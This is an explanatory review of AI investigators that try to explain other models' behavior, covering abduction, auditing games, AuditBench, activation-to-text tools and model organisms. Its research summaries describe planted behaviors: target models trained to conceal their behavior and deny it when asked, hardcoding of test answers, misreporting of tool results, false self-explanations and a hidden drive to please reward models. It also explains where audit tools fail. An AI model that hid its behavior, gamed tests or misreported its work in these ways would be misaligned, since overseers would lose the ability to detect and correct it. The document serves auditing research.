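# Can AI systems propose good explanations of other models' behavior?

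## What counts as a good explanation of a model's behavior

Large language models sometimes do things their developers neither intended nor foresaw, and developers increasingly ask another AI model to explain why. The *target model* is the model whose behavior needs explaining. The *investigator*, often an agent that can run experiments by itself, is the AI model that proposes and tests explanations. How well investigators do this depends on what counts as a good explanation, a question philosophers of science worked on long before language models existed.

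While Anthropic was training Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish or Arabic although the prompt was entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this typical case in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka, an apparent explanation, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

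### Three kinds of cause

Someone who asks "Why did the model answer in Russian?" may want to know which words in the prompt triggered the Russian, what computation inside the model led to the answer, or what training gave the model this tendency. A correct answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two, and each needs its own test.

To test whether something in the prompt causes a behavior, an investigator makes a *counterfactual edit*, which changes the suspected words and leaves the rest alone, and checks whether the behavior changes. Language models pick their words partly at random, so one reply to each version is weak evidence. Researchers therefore collect many replies to each version and compute the *behavior rate*, the share of replies in which the behavior occurs. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 replies per prompt. In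 one of its cases, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when two parameters had neutral names.

Causes inside the model are harder to identify. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *feature* is a direction or unit in those activations that responds to a recognizable kind of content, such as Texas or the Chinese language. Researchers test a claim about a feature by altering it and observing the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, recount an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the answer "Austin" appeared. When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". *Qwen-Scope*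 (2026) applies this kind of test to language switching by suppressing a feature for Chinese and counting how many responses still switch to Chinese.

The internal evidence in the Russian case was weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into written descriptions, and found "Russian" in the descriptions for a point in the prompt before the word "vodka". This shows that information about Russian was present. To show that the information caused the Russian reply, someone would have to alter it and see whether the reply changed.

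The researchers suspected that the behavior came from faulty training examples, in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. They later found such examples. The decisive test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether the language switching disappears. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says that the data "caused" the behavior, whereas the technical paper says that the discovery "corroborated" the hypothesis. "Corroborated" is more accurate, because finding matching data doesn't show that the data caused the behavior.

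Sometimes researchers know two of the three causes in advance. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the GAPERON models, whose pretraining data included a three-word Latin sequence that makes them switch from English to French or German. This is a *planted behavior*, one that researchers train into a model on purpose. They already know the trigger in the prompt and its origin in training, so they only have to explain which internal parts carry out the switch. Karvonen and colleagues instead count a claim as an explanation only if prompt edits can test it, and they leave internals and training aside.

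A person could do all of this for one strange reply, but doing it for many is difficult. Šekrst and Geld point out that an analysis like the Dallas one takes a lot of human effort for each prompt, while a production model has millions of features. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about earlier work that produced explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, far more than people could check. Karvonen and colleagues screen replies to tens of thousands of prompts, and an AI investigator then investigates a flagged behavior for about one or two dollars.

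### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term *abduction* for reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In his *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903), he described how a surprise upsets our habits of thinking, so that we need a new idea to connect it with earlier experience. He also gave abduction a fixed form, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Someone observes a surprising fact C; if A were true, C would be a matter of course; so there is reason to suspect A. The Anthropic case fits this form well, with the Russian replies as C and the mistranslated training data as A.

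The argument's conclusion is only a suspicion. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who comes home to a wet lawn and supposes that it rained, when a sprinkler would have left the lawn just as wet. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised a deeper problem in 1958. The second line of Peirce's argument already contains hypothesis A, so the argument cannot be how anyone came to think of A. Frankfurt considered reading the argument as a filter that picks out the ideas worth testing, but he rejected that too, because endlessly many hypotheses may account for a given fact. The encyclopedia answers that a hypothesis can imply a fact without explaining it satisfactorily, so perhaps only a few hypotheses pass the filter. This answer is less reassuring when the investigator is a language model, because it can write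 any number of explanations for one Russian reply that sound satisfactory.

Peirce's abduction gives us a reason to investigate a hypothesis further, whereas *inference to the best explanation* leads us to accept one after comparing it with its rivals. In a 1965 paper quoted in *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, Gilbert Harman argued that we must be able to reject the alternative hypotheses before we are warranted in accepting the favorite. He suggested judging them by which is simpler, more plausible, less ad hoc, and explains more. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, put the rule more carefully, saying that we should infer the best of the available competing explanations, provided that it is good enough.

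The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) describes Bas van Fraassen's objection that the chosen explanation may be only "the best of a bad lot", because nobody thought of the true one. Adding "none of the above" makes the list complete but hardly helps, since no specific predictions follow from it. Lipton's requirement that the chosen explanation also be good enough partly addresses the objection, but philosophers still lack a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers proposed the weaker conclusion that the chosen explanation is closer to the truth than its rivals on the list. An investigator that has compared four candidates can usually justify only this weaker conclusion.

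The word "best" is another source of error because it can mean two things. Lipton distinguishes the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would bring the most understanding if it were true. For example, it is very likely that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormative power", but this explains almost nothing. Lipton claims that scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness. The guide is imperfect, since the encyclopedia cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people grossly overrated the probability of simpler explanations.

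Lipton also gives more practical advice, which is to ask why one thing happened *rather than* another. Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that almost all the cases of childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital came from one of its two maternity wards. Causes common to both wards could not explain the difference. The explanation was that medical students came straight from autopsies to examine women in that ward only, and the fever there abated once the students disinfected their hands. The same question applies to the Anthropic case. Faulty training data may explain why the model answered in a foreign language rather than in English, but explaining why it answered in Russian rather than Arabic probably still requires identifying some cue in the prompt.

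Explaining a model's behavior involves both *generation*, which is producing candidate explanations, and *selection*, which is choosing the right one from a given set. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, finds that some studies test only generation and others only selection, though both call it abduction. The confusion goes back to Peirce, who described abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one. The distinction matters because a system that is good at selection will still fail if the true cause is not among the candidates. A multiple-choice test can't show whether the system would have proposed the true cause itself, because the test supplies it.

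Floridi and colleagues doubt that language models perform abduction at all. In their view, the models produce text that resembles explanation but do not check it against reality unless other systems add that step. This exception matters in practice because an investigator that can rerun the target model on edited prompts can make that check. The investigator also does not need to consider every rival explanation from the start. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* points out that scientists often respond to a new rival by designing another experiment to control for it, so support for a hypothesis builds up over time.

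### Four standards

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, writes about language models that explain human choices, but the warning carries over to models that explain other models. A system can predict a choice correctly and then attach a persuasive story that has nothing to do with how the choice came about. To earn credit for explaining, Wang argues, an account needs a stated target, evidence that separates it from weaker rivals, a test suited to the target, and a stated scope. For the behavior of a target model this comes down to four standards:

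- The explanation predicts new cases.
- Changing the cause it names changes the behavior.
- It comes with limits beyond which it no longer applies.
- It does better than named rivals.

The explanation "The model replied in Russian because the user mentioned vodka, which is associated with Russia" is fluent and simple and fits Peirce's pattern, but it predicts other cases badly. If cultural cues like this drove the switching, signs of the foreign language should appear in the activations after the cue. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, with switches into Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and the signs often appeared before any plausible cue. The model also still replied in Russian when champagne replaced vodka in the user's message. The explanation doesn't specify which mentions of vodka should leave the reply in English, or why early versions of the model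 switched only sometimes. The rival explanation, mistranslated training data, is better because it covers all five languages, while vodka covers one at most.

The rival explanation doesn't meet every standard either. No retraining experiment has tested whether changing the proposed cause changes the behavior, and the explanation doesn't specify which English prompts will get a reply in another language. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" showed that the model could reply in Russian without the word "vodka", but finding out whether the word made a Russian reply more likely would require measuring how often the model replies in Russian to each version of the prompt.

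### Counterfactual simulatability

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) measure the quality of an explanation by how well it lets an observer predict what the model would do on altered inputs. They call this *counterfactual simulatability*. Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would then expect it to answer yes to "Can penguins fly?" and can check by asking it.

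In their procedure, a language model writes new questions related to the explanation. People then judge whether the explanation logically implies an answer to each question, and questions without an implied answer are discarded. *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions for which the implied answer matches the answer given by the model being explained. *Generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of those questions, so an explanation scores higher when it implies answers to more varied questions. Both measures are necessary because an explanation can be precise by covering very little.

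An explanation can be factually correct and coherent but still mislead people about how the model will answer related questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 said that a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would conclude that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said no. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions with two possible answers, and found that the answers people inferred from an explanation matched the model's actual answers about 80 percent of the time. This measure, called precision, did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. That suggests that training models to give explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more accurate.

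A capable predictor may guess the model's answer to an altered input without any explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore tests the predictor twice, first with the original input, the model's original answer and the altered input, and then with the explanation added. It credits the explanation only with the improvement between the two tests.

An explanation can help predict a model's behavior without describing the mechanism behind it. Mills and colleagues imagine explaining a model's answers to calculus questions with a lesson in calculus. If the model usually gets calculus right, the lesson helps predict its answers but contains nothing about the model. (Their own benchmark avoids questions with objectively correct answers for this reason.) A copy of the model's weights predicts everything but gives a reader almost no understanding. *Evaluating Explanations*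 (2025) similarly argues that a network's full computational graph is not a good explanation, even though it is causal and falsifiable. In the paper's account, a good explanation is also simple, fruitful, and hard to vary, meaning that one cannot change its details at will without losing the fit.

The test therefore depends heavily on which altered inputs it includes. Šekrst and Geld give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. The hypothesis that Hans could calculate predicted his answers very well until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst tried questioners who did not know the answers themselves. Hans then failed, because he had been reading cues in the questioner's posture. Karvonen and colleagues are similarly cautious in their scoring. They often find their investigator's written explanations compelling but expect many to be partly wrong, so they count only the measured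 outcomes of the prompt edits as ground truth.

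## Finding the behavior that needs explaining

An investigator can only explain a behavior that someone has noticed. A reply in Russian to an English prompt is hard to miss, but policy advice that slightly favors one country's interests can go unnoticed for a long time. Nobody can count the behaviors that every search has missed, so researchers measure how well investigators search by using planted behaviors, for which they know the right answer.

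### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a behavior in a model, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic played such a game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their target model had a hidden motive to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a network that imitates human ratings, and developers use its scores to train language models. To plant the motive, the researchers trained the target model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of them. Three of the four teams uncovered the motive.

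People can't play the game again once they know the answer, and skilled auditors are not always available. In July 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's alignment blog, replaced the teams with AI agents, which can play the game repeatedly. Their agents could win with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to break activations into a small number of active features, but not when the autoencoder's training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way to search the training data.

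Both games used the same target model, so they could not show whether a tool that worked on it would work on others.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares tools across 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model made by Meta. Each target has one of 14 planted behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most replies, while others appear only in certain contexts. One model favors Russia's geopolitical interests when it discusses policy, another gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and another passes the tests for impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers.

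Half of the models learned their behavior from 6,000 chat transcripts, 3,000 of which demonstrated it. The other half learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing how a fictional assistant, PRISM-4, had shown the behavior in tests, and the model plays PRISM-4 during the audit. The researchers also trained every model not to admit its behavior when asked, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one. There are 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviors, two kinds of training data and two concealment methods.

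The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could talk to the target model and set the standing instructions that come before a conversation. After writing 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), it had to make ten guesses about the planted behavior. A *judge model*, a language model that scores answers, then decided whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every target model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

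| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts written in bulk | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the target model, in bulk | 53.2% |
| Replies with forced opening words, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

These rates are generous because one right guess in ten counts as a success. They measure whether the investigator can generate the right answer, but are little evidence of whether it would have picked that answer from its own list.

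With text completion, the target model receives the beginning of a document, without any chat format, and continues it. The *uplift* from this tool, or the improvement over the same investigator without it, was 22.5 percentage points. But nearly all the benefit depended on a helper model that wrote 20 or 100 varied openings at a time and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write each opening itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

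The tool also worked far better on models that had learned from documents than on models that had learned from transcripts. Its success rate on the document-trained models was 86.6 percent with weak concealment and 82.6 percent with strong concealment. The gains on the transcript-trained models were modest and largely disappeared with strong concealment. A model trained on documents about its own behavior tends to reproduce them when it continues a document. A behavior that arose by accident usually doesn't come from such documents, so the 58 percent figure probably overstates how often text completion would succeed on an ordinary model.

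Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group, trained on documents with weak concealment, and 22.2 percent on the hardest, trained on transcripts with strong concealment. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve added tools lowered the investigator's success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

### Why useful evidence can fail to help

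Whether an investigator finds a behavior can depend on which tool it has. One target model expresses skepticism toward AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. With chat alone, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with weak concealment. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because the list of active features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator kept asking about AI policy until the bias showed. On the same model, it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, and in 15 with bulk text completion.

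For the model that praises Anthropic researchers, the successful method was to have the target model write the user's side of the conversation. It produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic staff, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. This succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained version, both with weak concealment. No tool for examining the model's internals helped.

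Such cases are less common than the quality of the tools suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues also had a judge model check each tool's output, without an investigator, for strong evidence of the planted behavior. Several tools that did well on this check didn't improve the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Investigators often leave tools unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper model, the investigator never called it. Sheshadri and colleagues note in their blog post on the benchmark that agents often call even a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. Investigators also use tools cautiously. When they could force the first words of a reply, they often chose words that the target model would probably have written anyway.

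Noise does more damage, since it can leave an investigator worse off than having no tool. A model steered toward honesty often admits to faults it doesn't have, and the investigator follows up the false confession. Another tool, Petri, runs many test conversations from ready-made scenarios and summarizes the most worrying ones. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as they otherwise would. In half of those runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that investigators almost never raised on their own. Petri did help with one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, which investigators found in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But with Petri they found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, down from 60 with chat alone.

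Finally, an investigator may have the right evidence and still not reach the right hypothesis. For the model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Investigators responded by asking generic questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check whether the model was faking solutions. For the model that grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, Petri's summaries described the change explicitly, yet investigators mistook it for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The connection is obvious to someone who already knows the planted behavior, but an investigator has to come up with the hypothesis first, and many others fit the same evidence.

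Unused tools are the easiest of these three problems to fix, because software can call the tools automatically, as the helper model did. Fixing misread evidence depends more on the investigator itself. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, so results with a small model like Haiku 4.5 shouldn't be taken as a limit.

### Turning activations into words

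An *activation-to-text tool* is a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, or to answer questions about them. The two main kinds are activation oracles and natural language autoencoders.

An *activation oracle* answers questions about a model's activations. Training it requires activations whose content researchers already know, which they get by controlling the text. In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to work a logical paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response. The researchers record activations from the conversation and pair them with a question, such as how the assistant engages the user. They then train the oracle to give the known answer, that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. They hope that after many such examples the oracle will also answer correctly about activations whose content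 nobody knows. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that an earlier round of training improves the answers. In one common version, the model receives an activation from ordinary text and tries to reproduce the words that came just before it.

Activation oracles were among the best tools in AuditBench that use a model's internals. On document-trained models with weak concealment, they beat chat alone for 8 of the 14 behaviors. Their weakness is that a question can suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model took its user for a Russian speaker could guess a plausible "yes" without using the activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10 percent in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, confidently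 invented a story about how memorable a brand name was.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question and no known answers. Its training works as follows:

1. The researchers record an activation *h* while the target model reads a piece of text.
2. A copy of the target model, the *verbalizer*, receives *h* in the place of a word and writes a description of it.
3. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, sees only the description and produces an activation *ĥ*.
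4. Training changes both copies so as to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The reconstructor learns to land closer to *h*, and the verbalizer earns a higher reward for descriptions that make this possible.

The verbalizer writes nonsense when started from scratch, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where E is the average over many activations and *h̄* is the mean activation. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Training on the summaries alone raises the score to 0.3–0.4, and the full training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

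This procedure rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighboring words were more likely to be true. With further training, the reconstructions improved but the share of false claims stayed about the same. Readers can catch an invented quotation by checking the text, but they can't check a claim about what the model was "thinking" this way.

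The researchers tested the tool on a version of the model from the 2025 auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. To win, the investigator had to establish that the target model knew its habits were documented biases of reward models. In a typical winning run, the investigator asked for a recipe, noticed that the reply included chocolate, and applied the autoencoder to the reply. The resulting descriptions referred to the habit as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic reports that investigators with the tool but no access to the training data won between 12 and 15 percent of the time, while investigators without the tool won less than 3 percent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

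That is a large relative gain, but the investigator still failed in at least 85 percent of runs. It also had help that it wouldn't have with an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the tool to a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The tool was better at connecting an odd habit to its cause than at finding the habit, and it didn't significantly increase the number of habits that investigators found. It is also impractical for searching every word of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation.

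### What a tool adds to simply asking

An investigator with an interpretability tool may succeed for reasons that have little to do with the tool. If the target model would have explained its behavior when asked, the investigator didn't need to look inside it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues control for this by deciding in advance how honest each model's explanations will be.

Researchers trained 720 small models, based on Google's Gemma 2, to make yes-or-no decisions about whether to buy a car, watch a movie or flag a policy violation. Each case has ten attributes, and a hidden rule uses between one and four of them. Under one rule, for instance, the answer is yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned no explanations, and a third learned to cite a false rule built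 from entirely different attributes. The investigator, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes along with one more kind of evidence, and writes down the rule it infers. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 new cases, and the score is the share of cases in which the result matches the target model's decision.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanations learned | Correct explanations | False explanations |
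|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Asking the model to explain itself works at least as well as any tool when its explanations are correct, but slightly worse than not asking when they are false. Only gradients and relevance patching help in all three conditions. Gradients measure how strongly the decision would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and relevance patching refines the same idea. The other methods, including the *logit lens*, which translates activations from the middle of the network directly into words, give results close to those from the ten decisions alone.

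Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the observed decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. Then the best accuracy achievable with the tool exceeds the best achievable without it by at most

√(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that *W* carries about *Y* beyond what *D*, *V* and *X* already provide. If a full and correct explanation already settles every decision, *I* is zero and even a perfect view of the model's internals can't help.

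To see why most tools failed, the researchers looked at the scores that each method assigned to the attributes of a car. Whether an attribute belonged to the hidden rule accounted for 56 percent of the variation in scores with relevance patching, but 2 percent with the logit lens. The logit lens scores depended more on which attribute was being scored, which accounted for 47 percent of the variation. The logit lens might therefore show that the model was processing the car's brand, but not whether the brand mattered to the decision. The internal evidence in the Russian case has the same weakness.

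Even the best method was not far above guessing on rules with four attributes, where scores ranged from 57 to 61 percent. Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the investigator. After 78 attempts, the investigator scored one or two percentage points higher than relevance patching.

### How far planted behaviors stand for natural ones

All of these results come from planted behaviors, which researchers usually create by briefly training a finished model on a single subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Julian Minder and colleagues compared a model's activations before and after such training, on text unrelated to the planted behavior. Amplifying the average difference while the model wrote was often enough to reveal what it had learned. A natural behavior forms alongside thousands of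 others and may leave no such trace. If so, tests on planted behaviors overstate how well tools work on natural ones.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this suspicion by planting the same behavior in different ways. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behavior.) They trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each to believe false facts about baking cakes, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in conversations about the military. The seven training methods included demonstrations, synthetic documents and pairs of better and worse answers. One method tried to imitate how a behavior might arise naturally by mixing the relevant examples into the model's original training data. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often, which meant that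 a stronger behavior couldn't explain why a tool worked better on one model than on another.

The results still varied widely. The more natural method often produced the models whose behavior was hardest to identify, though not with every tool. Otherwise, the ranking of the methods varied by behavior, tool and base model. Szablewski and colleagues then trained 96 more models on text written by models that already had the behavior. Investigators using activation oracles identified the behavior in 41.1 percent of attempts on the directly trained models, but only 16.3 percent on the imitators. When the imitated model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers, the rate fell to 5.6 percent. The researchers suggest that the original training data has an unnatural style that makes a planted behavior easy to spot, and that an imitator picks up the behavior without the style.

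Minder and colleagues recommended mixing unrelated data into the training to make the traces fainter. Szablewski and colleagues tested this in eight comparisons using activation oracles, and found that it lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. The tools generally did best when they could compare a model with an earlier version of it, but many of the most advanced models have no natural counterpart to compare against.

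The evidence so far suggests that planted behaviors make the tools look too good, but they can also make the tools look too bad. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a behavior can damage the rest of the model. They reexamined 80 of the Pando models that had learned to answer only yes or no. On a scale where 100 percent means no difference from the original model, these scored 85.7 percent for chat quality and 46.7 percent for how natural their written reasoning looked. Some gave no reasons when asked. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, with the same hidden rules, the scores recovered considerably. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities improved most. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor result in Pando, although a correlation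 can't prove this.

The relationship varies by behavior. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in models that answer medical questions. Models that had kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the race bias, while models that had kept more of their chat quality revealed less about the gender bias. An investigator's success with questions alone correlated most strongly (0.79) with how often the target model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. This fits Pando's finding that asking works well when the model's explanations are correct.

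So no single correction can turn a score on planted behaviors into a score on natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many ways, and not treating any single model's result as meaningful by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise vary the training because nobody knows which version best resembles a future model with a real problem.

Their benchmark also contained a behavior that nobody had planted. After a first round of audits, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 of the investigator's transcripts for anything odd besides the planted behaviors. It found that some target models finished their answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened in about a fifth of the transcripts, almost all of them from models with the stronger concealment training. The researchers traced it to a mistake in the training data, where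 on average 11.2 percent of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all their experiments. The retraining tested their explanation, and such a test is missing in the Russian case. In the worst-affected model, the share of replies flagged for this fault fell from 66.3 percent to 0.6 percent, and the few that remained were false alarms.

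## Proposing candidate explanations

Language models usually guessed well in the most direct test of whether they can propose explanations for another model's odd behavior, but the test covered only four behaviors. Results are less encouraging in broader tests, in which models explain stories, illnesses, cyberattacks or altered logical systems. Much of the difference in results comes from how each test defines success.

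### Guessing the cause of a known behavior

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see their natural language autoencoder mainly as a source of hypotheses. A tool that is sometimes wrong can still suggest ideas, as long as the investigator tests them in some other way. Karvonen and colleagues asked whether an investigator needs such a tool to come up with the ideas at all. They took the four case studies in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a cause with it:

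- **Language switching:** The model answers an English prompt in Russian. The proposed cause is training data with translated prompts and untranslated responses.
- **Misreported tool result:** A calculator returns a wrong answer, and the model reports the right one without mentioning the discrepancy. It had already worked out the answer while reading the problem, and trusted its own result.
- **Planning in poetry:** The model completes a rhyming couplet. By the end of the first line, its activations already represent a candidate for the last word of the second.
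- **Answer thrashing:** The model keeps stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning reaches the right one. It had memorized the problem with a wrong answer during training.

Karvonen and colleagues described each behavior without giving its cause and had two Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, each list their five best explanations. Each model did this ten times per behavior. A judge model, Opus 4.8, then recorded how high on each list the published cause first appeared.

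| Behavior | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, top three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

The published cause was first in 57 of the 80 lists and among the first three in 74. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model will rarely fail to produce an approximately correct explanation of a given behavior within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the skill that most needs work is choosing among the guesses.

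Four cases are too few to establish such a general claim, and ten lists per behavior are also few. A score of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 31 to 83 percent. The choice of cases is probably a bigger problem. Researchers tend to publish case studies that end in a satisfying explanation, so the sample is missing behaviors that nobody could explain, which a model would be most likely to get wrong.

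The people who wrote the descriptions also knew the answers, and this can influence a description even if it never mentions the cause. Karvonen and colleagues summarize the calculator case as the model "silently ignoring" an incorrect output. Describing it that way requires knowing that the calculator was wrong and the model was right, which leaves few explanations besides the model having done the calculation itself. An investigator with only the raw transcript would have to establish both facts first.

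A match also doesn't show that a guess was true, because the reference answers came from the autoencoder and the researchers' interpretation of its output. For language switching, nobody has retrained the model to confirm the cause. The training data of both Opus models ends before the autoencoder paper appeared, so they can't have memorized the paper, but the data may include earlier discussions of similar behavior that could have helped them guess.

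The result does support the narrower claim that, in these four cases, a model given a good description of the behavior could have suggested every explanation the tool led researchers to. This holds whether or not the explanations are true, as long as the descriptions didn't reveal too much about them.

### When the behavior itself is unknown

Investigators do much worse at finding planted behaviors. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues, an investigator that could only chat with the target model missed the planted behavior about two times in three, even with ten guesses. Even investigators with good evidence often failed to reach the right hypothesis.

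These results are consistent because investigators start the two tasks with different information. Someone who knows that a model answers English prompts in Russian has one fact to explain, and it rules out almost every cause unrelated to language. An investigator in an audit has to find out what the model does before asking why, and almost any behavior is possible. The concealment training also removed many of the clues. To produce the training data, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model rewrite replies that came close to the planted behavior. They told it to avoid even indirect allusions to the behavior and to prefer generic content, even if the reply then seemed slightly off topic.

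Karvonen and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think interpretability tools can still provide useful hypotheses when someone scans many transcripts for anything unusual, or looks for the planted behavior of a specially trained model. They add that auditors often start with a hypothesis, for example that the model has recognized that it is being tested. A tool can then support the hypothesis, but the auditor didn't need the tool to come up with it.

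A description of the behavior isn't always enough to find the right explanation. Some investigators read that a model grew more enthusiastic and mistook this for sycophancy.

### Generation and selection on the same material

Asking for a list of five guesses is a lenient test of generation and doesn't test selection. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested both, using the definitions from the survey by Salimi and colleagues. They assembled 27 datasets from ten fields, including medicine, cybersecurity and the failures of AI agents, and gave eight language models 50 items from each dataset.

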